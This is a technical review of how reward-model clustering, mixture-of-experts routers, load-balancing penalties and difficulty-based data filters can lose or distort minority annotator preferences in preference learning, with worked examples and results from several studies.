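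The sign estimator does not remove the need to identify minorities with strong preferences. In the earlier example, a 60% majority mildly preferred A and a 40% minority strongly preferred B. A won most comparisons, although B had the higher average score. The sign estimator would also choose A, because it follows the majority on each pair and this population is not symmetric around its average.

Park and colleagues put the trade-off in the number of clusters into a formula. Their algorithm looks for the K reward models that maximize

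Σᵢ maxₖ log Lᵢₖ,

so each person counts only toward the model that fits them best. They then bound the total loss that people suffer from using their cluster's model instead of an ideal one. One term inside the bound is proportional to

dK log(n/d) / n,

where n is the number of comparisons per person and d is the number of features that the reward models share. This term grows with the number of clusters, and recruiting more people does not reduce it. Another term measures how much people's choices differ, on average, from those of their cluster, and it falls as the clusters become more uniform.

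A bound on the total loss does little to protect a small group. An average loss of 0.02 per person could mean a loss of 1 for every member of a 2% minority and none for anyone else. The theorem also assumes that people's tastes vary substantially in every direction that the shared features can represent, and that this variation grows in proportion to the number of people. That assumption fails if only a handful of people have a particular taste, no matter how many people the developer recruits.

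Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of clusters by checking performance on held-out data from each group. Accuracy showed no trend as the number changed. Judged by reward margin, four clusters looked best for both the country data and the personality data described earlier, even though the personality data contained only three personalities. If extra clusters widen the margins by exaggerating preferences, choosing by margin will tend to produce too many clusters. Even then, a small group may not get its own cluster, because the extra one may divide a large group.

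### Giving every cluster some of everyone's data

The leaky update that Kim and colleagues use to stabilize small clusters trains cluster k's reward model with these weights:

ωᵢₖ = 1 if user i belongs to cluster k, and ν otherwise.

ν was set to 0.05. Soft assignment also spreads a user's data across clusters, but it does so according to fit, so a user who clearly does not belong to a cluster has almost no weight there. The leak gives that user the same weight as a borderline user.

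The assignment rule multiplies each likelihood by a fixed cluster share, so a cluster that loses users does not get a lower weight in the next round. Kim and colleagues prove that, with fixed shares, no round can lower the objective that the algorithm maximizes. The proof does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best assignment of users to clusters.

Their simulated users judged short clips of robots moving. Each user had weights for three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait, and labeled a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. The researchers trained one robot controller per cluster and measured how well the controller for each user's cluster satisfied that user's weights. The next table gives the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users, with and without the encoder, the component trained in advance on the robots' movements.

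| Simulated robot | Hard, with encoder | Leak, with encoder | Hard, no encoder | Leak, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.555 | 0.545 |
| Ant | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.141 |
| Hopper | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.510 |
| Walker2d | 0.364 | 0.481 | 0.188 | 0.425 |

Both large gains came from Walker2d. Elsewhere the leak changed little, except in Hopper without the encoder, where it lowered satisfaction by 0.054. This suggests that the leak mainly protects against an occasional bad clustering, although four environments are too few to be sure. The worst-off 30% are the nine users whom the controllers served worst. They need not want the same thing, so they are not a minority in the sense that the gentle camp is.

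For a real minority, the cost of the leak depends on the group's size. If the sorting is perfect and a group makes up a share s of the users, outsiders supply this fraction of the weight in its reward model:

ν(1 − s) / [s + ν(1 − s)].

At ν = 0.05, outsiders supply 31% of the weight for a group that makes up 10% of the total, about half for a group of 5%, and 83% for a group of 1%. In the 90/10 example, a leak of 0.1 raised the gentle sub-model's rate of blunt choices from 20% to 48%, and a leak of 0.05 would still raise it to 39%. Making the leak smaller for smaller clusters would avoid this, but it would also stabilize them less.

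The experiments provide better evidence for another part of the method, fitting the reward models and sorting the users at the same time. The alternatives first summarized each user separately and then clustered the summaries. The researchers compared the results by silhouette score, calculated from the users' true weights. With two clusters, the joint method scored 0.64 and the best alternatives 0.62. With five, it scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though that alternative had access to the three qualities that determined the labels. Estimates for a single user are unreliable with only 50 labels, and pooling similar users helps.

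Clustering did not always help the people it was meant to help. In Hopper, Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. With 10 to 50 labels, clustering did much better overall than either a single shared reward model or a separate model for each user, but the shared model gave the worst-off users the highest or nearly the highest satisfaction of any method. That advantage disappeared as the number of labels grew, and the shared model's results for these users fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. At 500 labels, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction.

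### Fairness among the groups that the algorithm finds

A developer who wants to release a single assistant has to combine the sub-models again. Chakraborty and colleagues do this by repeatedly training the assistant to please whichever group currently gets the lowest reward. They compared the results with assistants trained on a single reward model, using GPT-4 to judge how often each assistant's responses beat those of the original language model. Averaged over the three pairs of groups, the win rates were as follows:

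| Assistant | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to please the worse-off group | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward model, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The second group, which was the minority at 10:1, did 12 points better under the fairness method than under a single reward model trained on the unequal data. The difference was only about 4 points against the single reward model trained on equal groups, which is the closer comparison because the clustering run used equal groups. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points if each prompt counts once.

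Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses by using the shared assistant rather than its own sub-model. A group that is hard to please under any assistant therefore does not automatically dominate training. Compared with ordinary DPO, their method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73 on the country data and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data.

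Both methods protect only the groups that the clustering found. Chidambaram and colleagues calculate regret from the sub-models' scores, and for the personality data they report it for four groups, although the simulation had three. If the loop in the 90/10 example stops with one blunt sub-model and one nearly indifferent one, either method will balance bluntness against indifference. Neither sub-model would represent the gentle camp's preference, so the assistant could have low regret for both clusters and still serve that camp badly.

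### What the simulations leave out

Simulated people make it possible to check an assignment against the truth, which is difficult with real annotators. But the way researchers generate these people determines which minorities can exist. In the country data, the simulation draws each simulated Mexican's answer to each question independently from the same national poll results. The 13% who oppose using the army on one question are therefore no more likely than other Mexicans to share views on other questions. No algorithm could discover a consistent group of dissenters within a country, because the simulation doesn't contain one.

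The simulated errors may also be spread more evenly across users than real ones. Kim and colleagues repeated their main comparison with 16% and then 28% of the labels altered, and clustering largely kept its advantage. But they drew every user's errors from the same mix of causes, such as random slips or too much attention to the end of a clip. Real errors could be more common among people who find the interface difficult or are judging responses in a second language. These people may look inconsistent even if their preferences are clear, and a small group of them would be harder to find than a small group of careful annotators.

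None of these four experiments varied the size of a known minority while the algorithm had to find it. A direct test would keep the groups' preferences and the number of comparisons per person fixed, reduce the minority's share from 50% to 1%, and count how many of its members ended up in a cluster of their own. It would also report accuracy using the sub-model each person was assigned to, not the one that served the group best. With 3,000 simulated people making 20 comparisons each, a 1% minority would have 30 members, and each share tested would need 60,000 comparisons, not many more than the 48,000 that Chidambaram and colleagues generated for their four countries.

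## Do mixture-of-experts routers preserve unusual preferences?

A mixture-of-experts reward model has sub-models, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets on an input. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces this design to 1991. An unusual preference can be lost in training if no expert learns it. Even if an expert does learn it, the preference can have almost no influence on the final score if the router gives that expert little weight.

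### How the router and the experts learn

In MiCRo, the model by Shen and colleagues, an existing reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numerical features, and each expert scores the response by a weighted sum of them. The router turns the prompt x into weights η₁(x), …, η_K(x) that add up to one. If pₖ is the probability that expert k gives to the annotator's choice, the loss for one comparison is

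−log[η₁(x)p₁ + … + η_K(x)p_K].

Minimizing this loss is a form of soft assignment. Expert k trains on the comparison with the usual soft weight γₖ, calculated with the router's output ηₖ(x) in place of the fixed group share. Each training step also changes the router's score for expert k in proportion to γₖ − ηₖ(x).

On the prompt about the novel, a blunt expert might predict the blunt reply with probability 0.8, and a gentle expert might predict it with probability 0.2. If their weights are equal and an annotator picks the gentle reply, γ is 0.8 for the gentle expert, and the router shifts weight toward that expert on this prompt. When the next annotator picks the blunt reply, the router shifts weight back. If 90% of annotators prefer the blunt reply, the weights settle at 0.9 for the blunt expert and 0.1 for the gentle one.

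### One prompt, one set of weights

Now a member of the gentle camp sends the same prompt. The router's only input is the prompt, so this person gets the same weights as everyone else, 0.9 and 0.1. MiCRo averages the experts' probabilities, which gives the blunt reply a probability of 74%, the population's average rate. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same architecture but averages the experts' scores. The blunt reply then leads by 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 1.11, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. Although the gentle expert predicts its camp's preferences exactly, an assistant trained on these scores would learn to be blunt with everyone.

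The cause is that the annotator's choice is available only during training, when γₖ uses it to direct the comparison to the expert that fits. In use, the model has to rely on ηₖ(x) alone, and making the experts more accurate does not change this.

To prevent one expert from dominating, MiCRo also has a penalty that pulls the weights toward equality on every prompt. This can distort a minority's expert. If the weights are equal and the population chooses the blunt reply 74% of the time, the best fit requires the two experts' probabilities to average 74%. Even if the first expert predicts the blunt reply with certainty, the second cannot go below 48%, although the gentle camp's true rate is 20%. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would let both experts match their camps' true rates and fit the choices equally well, but they incur a larger penalty, so training favors the distorted solution.

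### What MiCRo's experts learned, and what its router used

The experts in MiCRo's tests learned opposing preferences. One dataset, RPR, contains comparisons judged by different criteria, such as clarity or creativity. Shen and colleagues first trained ten experts without giving the router the criterion for each comparison. One expert matched 90% of the creativity judgments but only 28% of the clarity judgments. Another matched all the clarity judgments and a third of the creativity judgments. The experts could learn different criteria because creative and clear responses have recognizable features across many prompts.

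In a second stage, Shen and colleagues added the criterion to the prompt and retrained the router on 50 labeled examples per criterion. The router's target weights were proportional to ηₖ pₖ^(1/τ), with τ set to 0.001 or less. If one expert gives the correct choice a probability of 80% and another gives it 79%, a τ of 0.001 favors the first by about 290,000 to one. This stage is therefore effectively hard assignment, with the router learning to predict which expert will fit best.

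The second dataset in the table, HelpSteer2, has ratings on five qualities of a response.

| Criterion | Single model | Best expert | With the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR: clarity | 47.2% | 100% | 91.7% |
| RPR: scientific rigor | 33.3% | 95.2% | 81.2% |
| RPR: storytelling | 83.8% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| RPR: creativity | 68.1% | 90.3% | 62.9% |
| RPR: average of nine criteria | 65.9% | 92.1% | 82.2% |
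| HelpSteer2: complexity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 76.3% |
| HelpSteer2: average of five criteria | 76.3% | 81.1% | 78.3% |

The router improved on the single model on average but lost much of what the experts had learned. On creativity, the best expert was right 90% of the time, while the routed model did worse than a single model. Tripling the labeled examples raised its accuracy only to 66.7%. The best expert's figures are somewhat inflated, because Shen and colleagues chose it using the test results, and each RPR criterion had only 53 to 104 test comparisons.

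None of the RPR criteria was rare. Complexity comes closest to a minority preference, with 9% of the HelpSteer2 training comparisons, and accuracy on it also fell below the single model's. But the experts that did best on complexity also did best on verbosity, so complexity had no expert of its own. These criteria are also standards for judging a response, and the prompt stated them outright, whereas people in a real minority seldom state their preferences in the prompt.

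Later pruning could remove an unusual expert even if training preserves it. Shen and colleagues suggest merging experts whose predictions are highly correlated. If two camps disagree on one prompt in ten, their experts would agree on the other nine and could look redundant. Shen and colleagues also suggest disabling experts that favor the rejected responses in safety benchmarks. This is a sensible precaution against harmful experts, but it relies on the benchmarks' annotators having judged those cases correctly.

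### When only the best-fitting head learns

Some models make the assignment fully hard during training. In winner-takes-all training, a network has several output heads, and only the head with the lowest loss on an example learns from it. The loss for the example is

min(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K),

where ℓₖ is the loss of head k. Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, explain that, for squared error, each head of an optimally trained network predicts the average of the outcomes it wins. This result does not cover a head that wins nothing. Such a head receives no training signal, so it may stay wherever it started.

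For comparisons, this assigns each choice entirely to the head that gives it the highest likelihood, so in the 90/10 example the heads separate the choices rather than the camps.

Winner-takes-all models also need a way to choose among heads when there is no label. Letzelter and colleagues describe extra outputs called score heads, which learn to predict from the input how often each head wins. Here the score heads would learn 74% and 26%, the shares of the two choices, so they could not be used to tell which camp a user belongs to.

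*Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026) applies the same training rule to adapters, small add-ons that modify a language model's internal activations. It calculates how uncertain each adapter's predictions are, which needs no label. Certainty would not show whether a user prefers blunt or gentle replies either, because the blunt and gentle experts each predict their own kind of reply with 80% certainty.

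A common remedy for heads that never win is to relax the competition. One version gives every losing head a small fixed weight, much like Kim and colleagues' leaky update. Another, annealed multiple-choice learning, weights head k in proportion to

exp(−ℓₖ/τ)

and gradually lowers the temperature τ toward zero. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, τ = 1 gives ordinary soft assignment with equal group shares. For a gentle choice, the blunt head then receives a weight of 20%. At τ = 0.5 it receives 6%, and at τ = 0.1 about one part in a million.

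Annealing gives every head a chance to learn before assignment becomes winner-takes-all. *Compote* (2026) uses annealing to recommend products, but derives its learning guarantees for the winner-takes-all loss that remains at the end. For preferences, that final stage brings back the distortion caused by hard assignment, which stopping at τ = 1 would avoid.

### How experts collapse

Large language models use mixtures of experts mainly to save computation. A router sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to a few experts out of dozens or hundreds. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) reports that, without countermeasures, routers often end up using only a few experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that this happens because only the selected experts receive gradients, the signals that change a model in training. An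 expert with a small early lead gets more data, improves faster and then gets even more data, while the rest barely learn.

MiCRo's loss includes every expert, but it has a milder version of this loop. An expert with a router weight of 1% trains on most comparisons with a weight of about 1%, so it improves slowly, which tends to keep its router weight low. One expert's lead over another can also grow when both are equally good. Suppose two experts fit a comparison equally well and a third fits it badly. The change in the router's score for expert k is γₖ − ηₖ(x) = ηₖ(x)(pₖ/q − 1), where q is the probability that the whole mixture gives to the choice. The two good experts have the same pₖ, so the one with more weight gains more. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) discusses a similar theorem, in which training on several acceptable answers increases the lead of whichever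 is already ahead. The proof covers only a network with a single linear layer.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a router on preference data without the penalty that keeps all experts in use, and it collapsed onto one expert within the first 1,000 of 10,000 training rounds. The model then works as a single reward model, with no separate expert for any minority it might otherwise have represented.

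### Why equal use is not fair treatment

The usual countermeasure is a load-balancing penalty. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, give the standard form, which training adds to the main loss:

α × K × (h₁P₁ + … + h_K P_K).

Here hₖ is the fraction of items in a batch that the router sends to expert k, Pₖ is the average weight it gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With two experts, an even split gives 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, and a 90/10 split gives 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64. The penalty is therefore higher for the correct split of the 90/10 population than for an even split.

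Suppose a router could identify every annotator's camp, but a strong penalty forced it to use two experts equally. The expert for the gentle camp would have to take 50% of the data. The gentle camp supplies only 10% of all the data, so the other 40% would come from the blunt camp, and the expert would learn to choose the blunt reply 68% of the time. With four experts, each taking 25% of the data, it would choose the blunt reply 56% of the time. With ten, the gentle camp could have one expert to itself, leaving nine for the blunt camp. With K experts, a group therefore needs at least a 1/K share of the data to fill one, so a 1% minority would need at least 100 experts.

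A weak penalty does much less damage, because it can prevent collapse without forcing the router to use the experts equally. Yuan and colleagues use a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared differences between each expert's average weight and 1/K. With two experts, a 90/10 split would add 0.003 to the loss. Two correct sub-models lower the average log-loss in the 90/10 example by 0.073, so a router that could tell the camps apart would still gain by using them unequally.

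Batch composition also matters, because the penalty usually applies to each batch. In a batch of 16 random comparisons, a 1% minority is absent 85% of the time, yet the penalty still increases when the router leaves that minority's expert idle. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) points out that in language models, the small batches used to calculate the penalty often contain text from only one domain, so balancing them prevents the router from sending that domain to particular experts. If a batch contained only one annotator's comparisons, the penalty would likewise spread that person's choices across all the experts.

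Language-model researchers recognize the conflict between balance and specialization. *Latent Prototype Routing* (2025) notes that natural clusters of tokens differ greatly in size, so grouping tokens by meaning produces uneven loads. Omi and colleagues warn that pushing for uniform use makes experts learn redundant knowledge. One alternative, loss-free balancing, replaces the penalty with a small bonus for underused experts when the router chooses among experts. This avoids interfering with the main loss but still aims for equal use.

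Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, argue that equal traffic does not make experts equally competent. Their method gives more training weight to the experts with the highest losses. In their larger language model, it raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%, while loss-free balancing scored 64.3%. A similar method might help a minority that already has an expert, but it would not help one that doesn't. It could also give extra weight to an expert whose loss is high only because its annotators choose inconsistently.

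Less common languages are a real example of rare groups passing through a router. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how four open models route translations of the same passages. The models generally relied on fewer experts for languages other than English. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to balancing the use of experts on mostly English text, which leaves many experts specialized in English. The models were more accurate in languages whose middle-layer routing resembled English routing. For Bambara, a West African language, routing stayed different from English throughout the layers, and reading comprehension was close to guessing.

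When the researchers steered the middle layers toward the experts that English used for the same task, accuracy in the rare languages typically rose by 1 to 2 points. A math problem has the same answer in Bengali as in English, but the gentle and blunt camps want different replies. In a reward model, sharing experts can therefore transfer the majority's taste to a small group as well as its skills.

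### Balanced experts that all prefer the same things

Wang and colleagues examined what the experts in reward models represent. They trained five experts on SHP, a collection of comparisons between Reddit comments, and grouped the source forums into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models never saw these categories. The researchers compared a conventional mixture, MiCRo and a "sparse" version with three additional penalties:

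- The sparsity penalty rewards giving most of the weight on each prompt to few experts.
- The balance penalty rewards using all the experts about equally over a batch.
- The diversity penalty discourages correlation between the score gaps that different experts assign to the same comparisons.

They labeled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it had the most weight. Coverage is the share of categories assigned to at least one expert. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 most strongly routed test prompts that belong to its category. Specialization is the expert's accuracy in that category minus the average expert's.

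| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Purity | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 70.7% | – | – | – |
| Conventional mixture | 72.9% | 67% | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 42% | 50.3% | 0.2 points |
| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 100% | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

The conventional mixture and MiCRo gave nearly equal weight to all experts on every prompt, so training did little to make their experts differ. These two models were still the most accurate. A developer who chose a model by average accuracy would have picked one that missed a third of the categories.

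Further runs with different penalties separate the causes. In the next table, spread is 0 if one expert gets all the weight and 1 if all experts get equal weight. Each row comes from a single run.

| Penalties | Spread on each prompt | Spread overall | Correlation between experts | Specialization | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 | −1.0 | 70.7% |
| Sparsity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | −0.6 | 70.2% |
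| Balance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | −0.3 | 71.2% |
| Sparsity and balance | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.1 | 71.4% |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 69.6% |

With only the sparsity penalty, the router sent every prompt to one expert, which lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. With both the sparsity and balance penalties, it sent each prompt mainly to one expert and used all five about equally, but the experts had learned nearly the same preferences. Equal use of the experts is therefore no evidence that a model represents different tastes. The experts became distinct only when the diversity penalty was combined with both of the others. Without the balance penalty, the router again concentrated on one expert.

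The sparse mixture lost accuracy mainly on broad categories. In one run, it scored 7.1 points lower than a single reward model on academic questions, 4.4 lower on professional ones and 0.4 lower on cooking, but 0.8 higher on fiction. The exact figures are doubtful, since they average to a loss of 4.0 points, while Wang and colleagues report an overall loss of 0.9. They attribute the losses to the router often favoring the wrong expert. On academic questions, the expert labeled "fiction" was the most accurate, at 69.5%, but received only 24% of the weight, while an "academic" expert with an accuracy of 65.8% received 36%.

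These categories are topics rather than groups of people. An expert for fiction learns what readers of fiction forums generally like, and a reader with unusual taste in fiction gets the same expert as the rest. The dataset could not have revealed such a reader, because each comparison records which of two comments scored higher with Reddit's voters, which hides any dissent from the majority. The smallest topic made up 16% of the test questions, so the experiment also did not test whether the router would preserve preferences specific to a rare topic.

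### What distinct experts make possible

The sparse mixture was much more accurate than the conventional one once their routers were tuned on examples of the target preference. Wang and colleagues trained 20 experts on a general preference dataset, froze them, and tuned only the router on 50 examples of one RPR criterion. Averaged over seven criteria, accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.1% for the sparse mixture and by 9.57 points to 53.5% for the conventional one. With only five examples, the sparse mixture gained about 14 points.

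Creativity was an unusual preference here because a single reward model agreed with only 18.5% of the creativity judgments. With a few labeled examples, the sparse mixture's agreement rose from 29% to 60%, and the conventional mixture's rose from 18% to 29%. Distinct experts can thus retain information about a preference that the average model gets backwards, and a small amount of labeled data can recover much of that preference.

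The size of the sparse mixture's advantage depends on the setting. Its gain from adaptation was 2.7 times the conventional mixture's in the main experiment, 1.7 times with a different underlying reward model and 1.3 times with different training data. On five simulated users, each a different weighting of ten existing reward models, the sparse mixture gained 2.47 points and the conventional one lost 0.74. But the sparse mixture started almost two points lower, so it finished only 1.4 points ahead. These tests also used labels for the preference in question, which a developer has to collect from each new user.

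### Experts trained on real disagreement

Yuan and colleagues used comparisons from up to 100 human annotators, who judged pairs of short clips of simulated robots. PrefMoE has four experts and a router that takes the robot's movements in a clip as input. PrefMoE averages the experts' scores before calculating the loss, so each clip has one final score, whoever judges it. Mathematically, PrefMoE is a single Bradley–Terry model with a more flexible scoring function, so it cannot represent two annotators who consistently disagree about the same pair. The lower bound that Shen and colleagues proved for single models also applies to it.

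Robot controllers trained on the mixture's learned rewards still performed better than those trained on a single expert's. On six standard locomotion tasks, the average score rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. When the researchers reversed an additional 30% of the labels, the four-expert model kept 88% of its score and the single-expert model kept 74%. For the same total number of comparisons, the mixture's advantage was negligible with 10 annotators and large with 100.

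Yuan and colleagues conclude that the experts capture different annotators' criteria. Their evidence is indirect, because the scores measure how well a robot performs its task rather than how well the model predicts each annotator's choices. If a few annotators preferred slower but smoother movement, a model that ignored them could score higher. Yuan and colleagues also write that a single expert narrowly won on one maze task, which they attribute to a lack of diversity among the annotators, but their results table shows four experts ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

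The data would have allowed a more direct test. The researchers knew who had supplied which labels, which is how they could vary the number of annotators. With 2,000 comparisons from 100 people, each person supplied 20 on average, enough to sort nearly everyone in the 90/10 example.

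## What happens to inconsistent and to new preferences?

In the 90/10 example, a single reward model predicts that people choose the blunt reply 74% of the time. Its loss is −ln 0.74 = 0.30 on a blunt choice and −ln 0.26 = 1.35 on a gentle one, regardless of who chose or why. An annotator who chose the gentle reply may have clicked the wrong button or found the two replies almost equally good. They may usually like bluntness, but not about a first novel, or they may belong to the group that prefers gentle replies. These cases call for different treatment, but a developer who has only the loss cannot tell them apart.

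### The case for dropping what fits badly

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that very difficult comparisons do more harm than good. They measure difficulty by how badly a comparison fits models that did not train on it. They split the dataset randomly in half, train one model on each half with DPO, and score every comparison with the model from the other half. Three random splits give six models and three scores per comparison, which they average. Each score is the validation loss,

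−log σ(m),

where m is the reward margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains only on the comparisons with the lowest losses. It kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. On a smaller dataset, they kept the easiest 60%.

On a standard test of chat responses, dropping the hardest comparisons raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for a Mistral model, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama model. Simple labeling errors do not seem to explain the gains, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, which suggests that larger models can learn from some comparisons that are too difficult for smaller ones.

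The filter also removed useful material. The Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 30.4% under ordinary DPO to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the filter removing math examples, which tend to be difficult. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

The sample comparisons from Gao and colleagues show how taste can affect the measure. In the three easiest, the preferred answer was plain and the rejected one was full of giggling and baby talk. In one of the three hardest, the gushing, childlike answer was preferred. Gao and colleagues consider this a probable labeling error, and they may be right, but a comparison from someone who enjoys a playful tone would have the same high loss.

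*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, gives difficult pairs more weight than easy ones. It trains models to describe images without inventing details, so each pair contrasts an accurate answer with a false one, and a hard pair has a correct answer that the model has not yet learned. Where people disagree about what they like, giving hard pairs either more or less weight is risky unless we know why they are hard.

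### Minority choices have high losses by construction

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tracked reward margins during ordinary DPO training. They generated short dialogues about global issues from GlobalOpinionQA, with each opinion chosen about as often as in a country's polls. In both of the small language models they trained, margins rose on test examples that favored the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling on those that favored the least common.

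Some negative margins are unavoidable, because when two people choose opposite responses from the same pair, a single set of scores gives one of them a margin of +m and the other −m. If 74% choose A, the best fit is m = ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, so everyone who chose B gets a margin of −1.05.

Validation loss depends on this same margin and is high when the margin is negative, so Selective DPO ranks the comparisons that ordinary training gets wrong as the most difficult. Suppose every prompt divides the camps as in the 90/10 example. A filter that drops the hardest 26% of comparisons then removes every gentle choice, which means 80% of the minority's comparisons and 20% of the majority's. Only blunt choices remain, so no later sorting can recover the gentle preference. Real datasets also contain prompts on which the camps agree, and the filter would remove fewer gentle choices if other comparisons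 were harder still.

Yao and colleagues propose a different way to handle opposing choices, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO). It labels each comparison with the belief behind it, such as strong agreement with a policy. The model first generates a belief b and then a response y that expresses it:

P(y | x) = Σ_b P(b | x) P(y | b, x).

One part of GDPO's loss trains the model to produce beliefs in the population's proportions. The other applies DPO under each belief separately, so choices made from opposite beliefs no longer cancel out. In the paper's tests, GDPO matched the target distributions better than DPO did. But it requires a belief label for every comparison, and it does not identify what a particular user believes. If the two camps were the beliefs, the assistant would give gentle feedback to a random tenth of users.

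### Whose comparisons does a filter remove?

Apparently nobody has checked this for a difficulty filter. Gao and colleagues could not have checked it on UltraFeedback, because its preference labels come from a GPT model rather than from people (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*).

The closest evidence concerns filters that remove whole annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested three common methods of finding spammers, people who answer without doing the task. All three use only the labels, for example by measuring how often a person agrees with others. The tests used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 people who rated harmful language in one dataset and 40 of the 207 who answered a survey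 about online work in the other.

The filtering methods often removed sincere people who disagreed with the rest. On the survey, filtering never classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, two of the methods helped slightly, but only when they removed a few percent of annotators. When they removed more than about 5%, the average label moved away from the genuine annotators' labels. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and the recognizable ones tended to repeat one answer instead of answering at random. That tendency may not carry over to comparisons, since someone who always clicks the left-hand response is choosing at random if the order of the responses varies.

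In a smaller check, *PADMÉ* (2026) examined filters on 150 pairs of outputs from AI agents. Three people judged each pair and rated their own confidence. The filters mainly discarded pairs on which people disagreed, and the remaining pairs were not significantly more likely to be ones that people felt sure about. A filter that a developer thinks is removing difficult judgments may therefore be removing disputed ones.

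Dropping people for inconsistency also changes the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied 100 people who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the reason, filtering out inconsistent people makes the data stricter about harm. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to predict whom such a filter would exclude.

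An audit of a difficulty filter would need annotator identifiers and would have to compare removal rates rather than totals. In the 90/10 example, the filter discards the minority's comparisons at four times the majority's rate, but the totals could look reassuring because the majority supplies 69% of the discarded comparisons. Both the audit and Heckman's model for discarded data require the developer to keep a record of what was discarded.

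Filtering can also help a minority if the developer already knows who belongs to it. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps a minority's comparisons when a general reward model gets them wrong and drops those it gets right, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. This saves training effort but also removes the choices that moderate the minority's apparent preference. The gentle camp chooses the blunt reply 20% of the time, but the filter would keep only its gentle choices. The remaining data would therefore exaggerate the camp's taste, just as hard assignment of single comparisons does.

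### What a split vote leaves open

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the study of hateful and offensive posts mentioned earlier, examines whether richer training labels can preserve disagreement. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, the annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

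The study trained one model on majority labels, another on the proportions of the three votes, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. The first two were right on about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. The third did better on undisputed posts (83%) and worse on disputed ones (55%).

As in Belay and colleagues' tests, the correct answer is the majority's label, so these accuracies do not directly measure the loss of minority views. The rate at which predictions matched a dissenter's label is more relevant, and it was between 29% and 31% for all three models. Separate outputs therefore made almost no difference, and they had little chance to make one because the model averaged them before giving its answer.

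Some of the disagreement does look like a difference in values. The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73% highlighted substantially overlapping words, which suggests they noticed the same content and judged it differently.

But three annotators per post are too few to separate values from noise, according to the study itself. Suppose all annotators have identical views and each picks a wrong label 20% of the time, choosing equally between the two wrong ones. They would still disagree on 1 − 0.8³ − 2 × 0.1³ = 48.6% of posts, almost exactly the observed rate. Careless annotators might also confuse "hateful" and "offensive" most often, since those labels are closest in meaning. Comparing each annotator's labels across posts would help. The 106 annotators in the third model each labeled at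 least 50 training posts, enough to test whether the same people repeatedly choose the more lenient label.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions separate explanations that produce the same loss:

| Reason for the poor fit | Same question later | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person usually gives the expected answer | No consistent pattern |
| Close call | The answer changes about half the time | Answers are unstable wherever the responses are similarly good |
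| Value that depends on context | The answer stays the same if the context does | Answers change with the context |
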